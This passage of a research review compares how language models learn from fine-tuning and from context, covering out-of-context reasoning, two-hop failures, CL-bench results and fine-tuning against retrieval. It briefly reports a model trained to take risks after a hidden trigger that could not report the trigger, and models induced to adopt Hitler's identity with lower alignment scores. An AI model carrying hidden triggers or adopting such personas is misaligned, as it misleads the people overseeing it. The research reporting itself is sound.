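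They compared the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of them lay along the same line. LoRA had learned to do roughly this:

new activation = old activation + αv

where v is a fixed direction and α its strength. The researchers then dropped LoRA and trained v alone, adding it only at the codename in the city and function tasks. The model answered the test questions as well as before, or better.

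This favours the view that the conclusion forms during training. One vector attached to "City 12345" is unlikely to store thousands of distances for later use, but it could easily activate what the model already associates with Tokyo. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining builds a representation of the concept and circuits that use it, and that fine-tuning finds a direction that activates them.

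It also suggests why many documents work where one doesn't. Suppose each document pushes v partly in a direction they all share and partly in a direction of its own. After n documents, the shared pushes add up to n, while the others partly cancel and grow only like √n. For 5,000 documents, the shared pushes total 5,000 and the others about 71.

Several results complicate this picture:

- The learned vector did not resemble the obvious candidate, the model's activations for the real city minus those for the codename, and it differed from one training run to the next.
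- LoRA in all layers almost completely failed the test questions about cities and functions, probably because the extra freedom let the model overfit its training examples.
- When the model had to take risks only after a trigger phrase, it learned to do so but couldn't report that it had a trigger.

Another method, described in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, could test the timing directly by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. For facts stated in training, it showed that the model can retrieve the fact either while processing the name or at the last token before the answer. One could graft the weights in only while the model processes "City 50337". If the original model could then name the city and its food, the conclusion must already have been attached to the codename.

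### Two facts learned separately

Some conclusions can't form this way. Suppose one document states that Russ's wife is Hay, and another states that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Connecting Russ with Showing doesn't make any training example easier to predict, so the model has to make the connection when someone asks where Russ's wife was born.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested 693 invented chains of this kind on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts. Every fact and question came in 30 wordings.

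The models learned the separate facts and could mostly combine them when allowed to write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. Throughout training, the two open models assigned the right answer about the same probability as a random one, so they showed no sign of even partial learning.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3. A transformer processes its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the first is stored in a later layer. Random placement should still give the right order about half the time, so this alone can't explain a score at chance. Training the first fact in layers 0 to 12 and the second in layers 12 to 24 forced them into the right order but made no real difference. An extra loss that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally while it read the question made no real difference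 either.

The same model could answer some questions that combined two facts, without writing out its steps, when both facts were in the prompt among ten other chains. It also succeeded when each pair of facts shared a training document, perhaps because the document trains it to predict "Showing" directly after "Russ".

Their proposed explanation is that the model learns "Hay" as an output for one fact and as an input for the other, and that these two representations don't match. The toy model used earlier for the reversal curse, with its prompt vectors u and answer vectors v, makes this concrete. Training on the two facts stores

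W = u_Russ v_Hayᵀ + u_Hay v_Showingᵀ

Looking up Russ gives roughly v_Hay. Feeding this result back in gives

v_Hayᵀ W ≈ (v_Hay · u_Hay) v_Showingᵀ

If the two vectors for Hay are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the chain fails. Having the model write "Hay" down fixes this, because it then reads the word back in as u_Hay.

A model can sometimes combine a fact from fine-tuning with one it learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without written steps. It knew about 65% of the real-world facts needed, so it missed most of the connections it had the knowledge to make. Pretraining may have brought the two representations of a familiar thing like Scala closer together,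 though Balesni and colleagues don't explain why having one pretrained fact helps. The food questions about City 50337 are a similar case, since the model already knew what people eat in France.

### Inferring the chatbot from its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the chatbot experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of them and asked for its name and how it behaves. To answer, the model must find the stored description that best explains the conversation, a kind of inference known as abduction.

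After a few replies in German, GPT-4o could infer that it was Pangolin. It mostly failed to name Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. It named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could rely on the conversation itself for the description.

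One clear success in six attempts is weak evidence, and answering in German is the easiest of the three behaviours to notice. The reversal curse may also have affected the results, if most of the descriptions gave the name before the behaviour.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already been trained on the description of Axolotl learned this pattern more strongly than one that hadn't. Berglund and colleagues had earlier found a stronger effect of this kind in LLaMA-7B. They used reinforcement learning with a large hidden reward for answering in German, and the prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the model that had been trained on Pangolin's description answered in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never discovered the reward.

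### True and false associations

Gradient descent can teach a model false conclusions, because the model can learn patterns in the training data whether or not they reflect anything real. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is trained on people who live in France and speak French, and on the fact that Raul lives in France. The model then infers that Raul speaks French. If the other people in France instead code in Java, it infers that Raul codes in Java.

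The researchers fine-tuned five open models from 2024 or earlier on invented people. Each dataset paired five facts with five "implications". The models saw the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20% of the people, and had to supply it for the rest. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top:

| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
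|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Only five of the ten candidates are of the right kind, so a model that had only learned to answer with a colour would average a rank of 2. Most of the scores are better than that, but a few aren't, and the results for the arbitrary pairings were less consistent than those for the true one. Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations, which is a little harsh, since a person who had met only Java programmers in France might also guess Java for Raul.

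Their explanation uses the same preference for a small nuclear norm that Ma and colleagues used for their identity bridge. Take a table with rows for Alice and Raul and columns for "lives in France" and "codes in Java". Training fills three cells with 1 and leaves x open, because it never mentions Raul's programming:

| | Lives in France | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

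As with the identity bridge, the nuclear norm is lowest when x is 1, so gradient descent on a product of two matrices fills in the Java link. Gradient descent on a single combined matrix instead favours a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is lowest when x is 0. Huang and colleagues proved this difference for one-layer transformers. In their simulation, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two separate matrices got the unseen implications right.

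They also proved a lower bound on how far the expected answer's score exceeds the others', in units of the margin that the training examples must reach:

margin ≥ min(√(people with both facts / people with one), 1)

If one person in four has both facts, the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. It stays above zero as long as at least one person in each group has both, which fits the finding that four such people per group were enough for the real models. The formula doesn't depend on whether one fact causes the other.

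A related result comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. By a first-order approximation, a gradient step on a fact changes the loss on some other statement by

change in loss ≈ −η ∇L(fact) · ∇L(other statement)

Training on a fact should therefore also teach an implication of it when the two have gradients that point the same way. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) reports a strong correlation between gradient similarity and whether updates carry over to implications, across several models and editing methods. But the gradients of a fact and its negation were also very similar, so an update that makes a statement more likely can also make its negation more likely, which sound inference would not do.

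### Which conclusions the model is ready to draw

If fine-tuning mostly connects new names to existing knowledge, its success should depend on how pretraining organized that knowledge. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) proposes an explanation of how models fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can correctly answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In this account, some components store the new fact as a change in weights, while earlier components query it and later ones process it, for instance by going from a city to its language. The model learned to query and process facts in pretraining, so fine-tuning has to supply only the new fact.

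Feng and colleagues also found that a model can store a fact in early or late layers, and that each location leads to a different kind of generalization. A model that has stored a fact may therefore be able to use it for some kinds of questions but not others.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, looked for a property of the pretrained model that predicts which new conclusions it will draw. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on some places and their labels, without mentioning continents, and tested it on other places. A model that has learned to label Paris "crab" should give Munich the same label, though no training document states the rule.

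Before fine-tuning, they had also trained a linear classifier to predict the continent from the model's activations at the place name. Across 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, relations that were easier to predict this way also generalized better, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation.

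A model can thus recall where Munich is and still fail to extend the label to it. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also resembled the classifier's. If a model gave Munich the label for Asia, Asia tended to be among the classifier's top guesses for Munich. This is only a correlation, since Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a relation easier to read improves generalization. But it fits the finding that a single added direction can produce out-of-context reasoning, because a linear classifier also relies on directions.

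### Identity from a few biographical facts

In-context learning can also produce unstated conclusions, sometimes from very little evidence. For *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the context of Llama 3.3 70B, as if the model had given the answers. None of them named him, though one, for instance, gave a birthplace in Austria near the German border. After about six such facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time when asked biographical questions such as its name. Its replies to unrelated questions also changed. Their average score for alignment, meaning roughly how acceptable they were, fell from about 92 to 53 on a scale from 0 to 100.

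An earlier paper had produced the same shift by fine-tuning, and Berczi and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 on 90 facts. The model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes and 99% after five. With the facts in context instead, GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%. They describe both routes with one equation:

log-odds of the identity = starting value + evidence in context

Each fact in the context adds to the evidence, while fine-tuning raises the starting value. This would explain why the fine-tuned identity was hard to shift. Ordinary assistant answers placed in the context as counter-evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of training, but only 14% after five.

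In-context learning did not match fine-tuning in every case. The earlier paper also changed models' behaviour by fine-tuning them on names of German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, but putting up to 90 such examples in context had essentially no effect. Berczi and colleagues suggest that in-context examples work only if they point to a character the model already knows well.

The two routes may also lead to different conclusions. A reader who tried to replicate the in-context result found that Llama often remarked on the pattern, for example noting that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that the in-context shift is "largely role-play", because the model infers which character the user wants and plays it. Their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned models take on the identity more fully.

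## Where does learning from context fail?

In the earlier comparisons, in-context learning did best when the question pointed to the facts needed to answer it. It does much worse when the context is a long manual whose rules the question doesn't mention, or a record of observations whose pattern the model has to work out. Longer contexts also tend to lower accuracy, and they use a lot of memory. Stronger models make some of these mistakes less often, and fine-tuning avoids a few of them but usually has other drawbacks.

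### Rules that the model reads but misses

Dou and colleagues' benchmark CL-bench, which puts everything a model needs in its context, tests this on a large scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from answering from memory, the experts invented material (such as a programming language), altered real material (such as a scientific definition), or chose obscure or very recent material. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026).

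Each task has about 17 yes-or-no criteria on average. GPT-5.1 checks every answer against them, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets them all. Two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's verdicts more than 90% of the time, as did human checkers on 100 answers.

Ten models averaged 17.2% when the benchmark came out in February 2026. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, lower than its predecessor. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, which required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment, the models averaged 11.8%.

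Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors in failed answers, which often contained several kinds:

- In 55 to 66% of failed answers, depending on the model, the model ignored something in the context.
- In 60 to 66%, it misused something.
- In 33 to 46%, it broke a formatting rule.

The better models ignored the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the others. In one task, a user wanted an urgent drone delivery of dangerous goods and told the model to call a function that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace request the manual required, as well as the drone's number and destination.

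Because the grading is strict, these scores understate how much the models get right. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one criterion in 281 tasks. If it had met those criteria too, it would have solved about 37% of the tasks.

Local rules, rather than facts, made up 75% of the criteria the model missed in the 281 near misses. In one example, a context of 40,000 tokens describes a stream of numbered events and requires an exact warning label whenever a number is missing. The user asks for a log of anomalies, and a model that notices the gap but leaves out the label fails. Only 23% of such rules could be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the context.

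The model can find these rules if someone asks for them. When Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list the rules before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the criteria of this kind. They then had it draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model turns the context into a set of written skills before it starts. Both helped every model tested:

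| Model | Extra step | Solved without it | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | List of rules | 22.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | List of rules | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | List of rules | 14.1% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Written skills | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Written skills | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written skills | 11.1% | 16.5% |

Zhong and colleagues showed the model sample lists from other tasks, which may have taught it what graders tend to look for. But giving it a different task's list lowered the score below the starting point, so the particular rules mattered.

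None of these models is among today's strongest. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark, tests models on everyday material such as group chats and fitness logs. The later GPT-5.4 came first of ten models on it, with 19.3%. The newest models still miss rules in long documents. On HANDBOOK.md, the data company Surge AI's test of whether agents follow company policies, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, and Gemini 4 Argon has 36.6%. These scores come from a different test, so they don't show how much models have improved on CL-bench.

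None of these studies fine-tuned a model on the same documents. Plain fine-tuning on a manual would probably not help much, because the model would have to recall a rule without any cue in the request, and fine-tuned models are bad at that. Fine-tuning on many correct answers could teach the model the rules, but someone would have to write those answers first.

### Examples that differ from what the model expects

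A context can also show the model what to expect through examples. Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, argue that a model's pretrained expectations about categories hardly move in response. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models from 2024 to generate realistic credit card records. Each model saw up to ten real records in its context, or trained with LoRA on 10% or 50% of the dataset. After 10,000 valid records, the researchers compared the generated proportions Q with the real ones P:

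distance = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the proportions match and 1 if the two sets of records share no values. It came out as follows for the cardholder's job, which has 494 possible values, and gender:

| What the model had | Qwen2.5: job | Qwen2.5: gender | Mistral: job | Mistral: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 records in context | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
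| LoRA on 10% of the data | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| LoRA on 50% of the data | 0.14 | 0.01 | No valid records | No valid records |

With records in context, both models kept giving a few common occupations. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in and conclude that only changing the weights can fix it.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because fine-tuning had far more data. The most common job accounts for 0.75% of the real records, so the jobs in ten records can cover at most 7.5% of the real records. A model that learned these jobs perfectly and used no others would still be at a distance of at least 0.925. To do better, it would have to predict the names and frequencies of hundreds of jobs it had never been shown. The gender column is also evidence against lock-in. Ten records shifted both models' outputs a long way, but in the wrong direction,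 perhaps because ten people are too few to show the true split.

The same problem affects the result on fraud. Neither model generated any fraudulent transactions from examples in context. But only 0.58% of the real transactions are fraudulent, so a random set of ten would include at least one fraudulent transaction only about 6% of the time. A fairer test would fill the context with hundreds or thousands of records. The number-sorting study by Confavreux and colleagues is better evidence that pretrained expectations persist, because it used the same examples for in-context learning and fine-tuning.

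Fine-tuning reproduced the proportions much better, but it caused other problems. After LoRA on 10% of the data, 41% of Mistral's attempts were not valid records, and after LoRA on 50%, it produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts. On average, the fine-tuned Qwen model's records were closer to real records than real records were to each other. This suggests that it had partly memorized its training data, although at most 0.1% of its records were exact copies. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen generated only 12 to 14 fraudulent transactions, where the real rate would give 58.

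### Documents that contradict the model

The conflict is stronger when a document contradicts something the model learned in training. Some CL-bench contexts do this by altering real facts, but the main results group tasks by subject, so they don't show how much harder a contradiction makes a task.

The equation that Berczi and colleagues used for their Hitler experiment adds the evidence in the context to the model's starting log-odds. If the equation applies more broadly, a document may not be enough to replace a familiar answer. For example, if a model initially gives the old answer 1,000 times the probability of the new one, and a document shifts the odds by a factor of 100 toward the new one, the old answer would still be 10 times as likely. For an invented fact, where both answers start out equally likely, the same document would make the new answer 99% likely. Tests with invented facts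 may therefore make in-context learning look better than it is on familiar subjects.

This fits the finding that counter-evidence worked less well after longer fine-tuning. But that finding concerned a persona, and ordinary facts may behave differently. A stronger model's resistance to documents in its context might also be justified, since some documents are wrong.

Fine-tuning doesn't fully resolve such conflicts either, since the models that Davidson and colleagues trained on a changed answer still accepted the old one.

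### A map that the model can't use

Sometimes the context changes a model's representations, but the change doesn't help the model answer. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) introduced a way to study this. A program places common, unrelated words on a grid, moves at random between neighbouring squares, and records the word on each square it visits. The model is given only the resulting list. If "city" and "wing" are neighbours on the grid, the model can learn this only from the list, because nothing in pretraining connects the two words.

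After a long enough walk, the model's activations for neighbouring words become more similar, as if it had drawn a map. One measure of this is

energy = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Divided by the same sum over all pairs, the energy falls as the map forms.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such maps. They gave four open models walks through 16 or 25 words arranged in a grid or a line. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had 4 to 27 billion parameters. When a model continued the walk directly, it reliably chose a neighbouring word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, it often failed, even though the two cases differed by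 only a few formatting tokens and the map was at least as accurate in the second.

In another task, the model saw the walk and then examples that paired words according to a rule, such as each word with the one two squares below it. It had to apply the rule to a new word. The models did best on the 16-word grid, with about 40% accuracy, but for a rule of one square, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would already give 33%. Some models scored above 75% on that grid when they were instead given the coordinates of every word, so applying the rule was not the main obstacle.

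The map was also less accurate in the activations for the rule's examples than in those for the walk. This may be because a transformer starts from a word's ordinary meaning each time it reads it, and the map appears only in later layers. Lepori and colleagues speculate that making the map available to earlier layers could help. Balesni and colleagues found that models failed to chain separately learned facts, which may be a similar problem in the weights.

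Written reasoning helps somewhat. The 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini got nearly everything right when the prompt stated the layout. When the prompt didn't, Gemini could still usually identify that the walk came from a grid of the right size, though the grading didn't check whether it could place the words correctly. Removing the reasoning lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro but sometimes raised those of the smaller Flash model.

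Newer models are much better at related tasks. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of unconventional scientific thinking, GPT-5.4 solved 0.9% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 21.7% for GPT-5.5 and 26.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. In another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, models play games without being told the rules. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, describes a game based on reflection in which GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but kept considering other games, such as Tetris, and never acted on it. Opus 4.7 more often settled on a theory and acted on it, but the theory was wrong.

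Claude Opus 5 then raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Later models have passed it. During testing, Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote out equations for reflections. This fits the grid results, where models could use the layout once it was in words. It doesn't show that newer models use their hidden maps better, since they may just be better at writing down what they find.

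Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning at identifying the unknown city, but for that task the model only had to make a link to a city it already knew, which is easier than building a new map and applying a new rule to it.

### What more text does to accuracy

All these failures occur in contexts well within the models' limits. CL-bench inputs average only 10,400 tokens, so length can't be the main reason for the low scores, though it does seem to make them worse. Dou and colleagues found that longer inputs lowered the solving rate of every model they analysed. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell the most, by more than 20 percentage points from inputs under 15,000 tokens to those over 120,000. But the paper also reports that the longest input is 65,000 tokens, so it's unclear what the over-120,000 group contains. Longer inputs may also come with harder tasks. Tasks that require finding patterns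 in data, for instance, have the longest inputs and the lowest scores.

In *CL-bench Life*, where contexts run to 170,800 tokens, context length did not correlate strongly with solving rate. Models often had trouble telling people apart in group chats. This suggests interference, in which the model confuses the item it needs with similar ones.

The attention formula shows why similar items do more harm than unrelated text. Suppose the right entry in the cache scores g points higher than each of n other entries. The softmax then gives it this share of the attention:

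share = 1 / (1 + n·e^(−g))

| Other entries | Unrelated text (g = 10) | Similar items (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 94% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 13% |

Similar items also do more harm when their values mix with the right one, because those values look like possible answers. For example, a message from the wrong member of a chat still contains a name and a date. Real models have many attention heads and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so the figures only illustrate the effect.

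Irrelevant text doesn't seem to be the main problem, because searching the context for the relevant parts helps little, if at all. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods on CL-bench, including several that retrieve or reorganize passages. None improved on the full context by more than one percentage point, and most did slightly worse. A search based on the user's question tends to miss the rules that the question doesn't mention.

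More text doesn't always help, even when all of it is relevant. Extending the walks didn't help the open models use their maps. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the map of a 16-word line formed quickly and then collapsed as the walk went on. But keeping a full history can beat more elaborate systems. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which uses sequences of tasks where earlier ones help with later ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranks first of 12 systems, slightly ahead of the same model in the coding agent Claude Code.

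A fine-tuned model doesn't have to search a long text each time, but similar items can interfere with each other in the weights as well. Zucchet and colleagues saw this when learning facts about new people overwrote what a model knew about earlier ones.

### What the cache costs and what clearing it loses

A long context is also expensive to keep. Tencent's *Hy3 preview*, an open model from April 2026 with 295 billion parameters, has 80 layers. In each layer, its 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and every key or value is a vector of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token needs

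2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A full window of 262,144 tokens therefore takes up about 86 GB. The weights take up 590 GB, but all users can share them, while each user with a different context needs a separate cache. Seven users with full windows would need more memory for their caches than for the model. Without shared keys and values, a single full cache would take up 687 GB.

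An operator can save the text, which is only about 1 MB, and rebuild the cache from it. By the earlier rule of thumb, rebuilding takes about 11 quadrillion operations, based on the 21 billion parameters the model uses per token, plus more for attention.

Often, though, an operator saves only a summary, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. Something like the grid is especially easy to lose because no sentence in the walk describes it. It survives only if the model managed to put it into words before the operator cleared the cache. Fine-tuning avoids the extra memory needed for each user, and an operator can also train a small cache or adapter to replace a long context.

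## How well does fine-tuning on new documents work, and what does it damage?

Storing documents in a model's weights would remove the need to keep them in context. But training on unmodified documents usually improves the model's answers only a little, and much less than putting the relevant passages in its context. Training on questions and answers about the documents raises scores far more, though partly because the test questions resemble the training questions. Learning new facts this way also tends to make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew.

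### Fine-tuning against retrieval in 2023

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first direct comparisons of continued pretraining and RAG. They used three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023: Mistral, Llama 2, and Orca 2 (a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions). For continued pretraining, they trained each model on a set of Wikipedia articles for up to five passes. For RAG, a search program added up to five passages from the same articles to each question.

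Some of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and covered subjects such as anatomy that the models had already seen in pretraining. Three models, five subjects and two prompt formats gave 30 comparisons. Continued pretraining improved on the original model in 22 of them and made it worse in 6. RAG improved on the original model in all 30 and beat continued pretraining in 28. The main results slightly overstate RAG's advantage because, for at least anatomy and astronomy, they use whichever number of retrieved passages worked best for each model.

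To test new facts, Ovadia and colleagues had GPT-4 write 910 questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. For some of the training runs, GPT-4 also wrote ten paraphrases of each passage. Guessing would give 25%:

| Model | Original model | Continued pretraining | With ten paraphrases | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
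| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases, which fits the biography experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, but continued pretraining with ten paraphrases was still much less accurate than retrieval. Retrieval was easy in this test because each question came from a single passage in the store.

Training on the articles also made the models worse at using them in context. With RAG, Mistral scored 87.5% before continued pretraining and 81.0% after it, and Llama 2 fell from 58.5% to 32.6%. Training on paraphrases of the articles made these drops smaller but didn't eliminate them.

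### Why questions and answers seem to work better

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) added supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers to the comparison, and used questions that combine several facts. It again used small, old models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B.

One set of over 10,000 questions, with four options each, covered events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. The other was QASC, an existing set of science questions with eight options. The scores across the three models were:

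| Questions | Original model | Continued pretraining | RAG | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events of 2024 | 28–33% | 32–39% | 65–75% | 81–88% |
| Science (QASC) | 34–46% | 34–45% | 60–76% | 78–87% |

Fine-tuning therefore came either first or well behind RAG, depending on the training text. The difference between the two training objectives could explain some of this. Continued pretraining spreads the loss over every token of an article, and few of those predictions resemble answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning puts all of the loss on the answer. According to the task-cue account of Lampinen and colleagues, the model then learns to connect the fact with the kind of cue that the test will use.

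However, much of the gap may come from overlap between the training and test questions rather than from knowledge of the events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token passages. A passage that short contains only a few facts worth asking about, so many test questions were probably reworded training questions. A model can answer those by recalling an answer it trained on, without combining any information.

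The scoring differed too. The supervised models had a classification head, an added output layer that picks an option directly. The other models had to give the highest probability to the right letter, which is a separate skill, and two of the three had no instruction training. The science results suggest that this difference mattered, because the supervised models led RAG by a similar margin there even though the test questions weren't written from the training questions' passages.

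Another reason for doubt is that Yang and colleagues applied LoRA only to parts of the attention layers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model learned about 1% of new facts when only its attention layers were trained, and about 95% when the whole model was. If the 7-billion-parameter models behave similarly, continued pretraining had little chance of storing the events, and the high supervised scores must come largely from something else.

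A better test would train the model on all the articles and on questions about half of the events, then ask about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with their biographies. Training another model on the questions without the articles would also help, by measuring how well a model can score through skill at multiple choice alone.

### New facts push out old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured how learning new facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and questions based on real facts, such as "Where is Paris located?".

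To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked it every question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They sorted the facts into four categories:

- HighlyKnown (24% of the facts): the most likely answer was always right.
- MaybeKnown (23%): it was sometimes right.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): it was never right, but some random samples were.
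- Unknown (36%): no answer was right.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, for up to 50 passes. The model learned the known examples much faster. Its accuracy on separate test questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. With more training, it learned the rest and its test accuracy fell. A linear equation described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

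test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the dataset made up of Known examples that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of Unknown examples it has learned. If the dataset is half Known and half Unknown, learning the Unknown half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The four-point drop understates the damage because the average includes many questions that the model could never answer. The damage is clearer in a model trained only on Unknown facts, whose score on HighlyKnown test questions fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8% by the end of training. The harm also reached kinds of facts that the training data didn't include, though each Unknown example did less harm there (3.0 instead of 8.3).

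Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, found the same order in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. It scored 33.0% when fine-tuned on facts it knew, 29.3% when fine-tuned on a mixture, and 27.6% when fine-tuned on facts it didn't know.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on Unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know", training for longer didn't lower accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. But this change also removed the new facts, so we can't tell whether the harm came from the habit of guessing or from storing the facts. Stopping training early also avoids the damage, but it does so by leaving most of the new facts unlearned.

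### Little-known facts and shortcuts

Fine-tuning can cause problems even when the facts aren't new to the model. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, compared fine-tuning on well-known and little-known facts, using 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. In their most careful test, the training questions were about countries, sports and occupations, and the answers were always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They split these questions in half by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, and both halves taught the same answers. The test questions had other answers.

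Models fine-tuned on the popular half scored 44.5%, compared with 37.4% for the unpopular half. The model scored 20.1% before fine-tuning, so training on little-known facts still helped overall here, but less. On MMLU history questions, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data and 58.8% after training on all of it.

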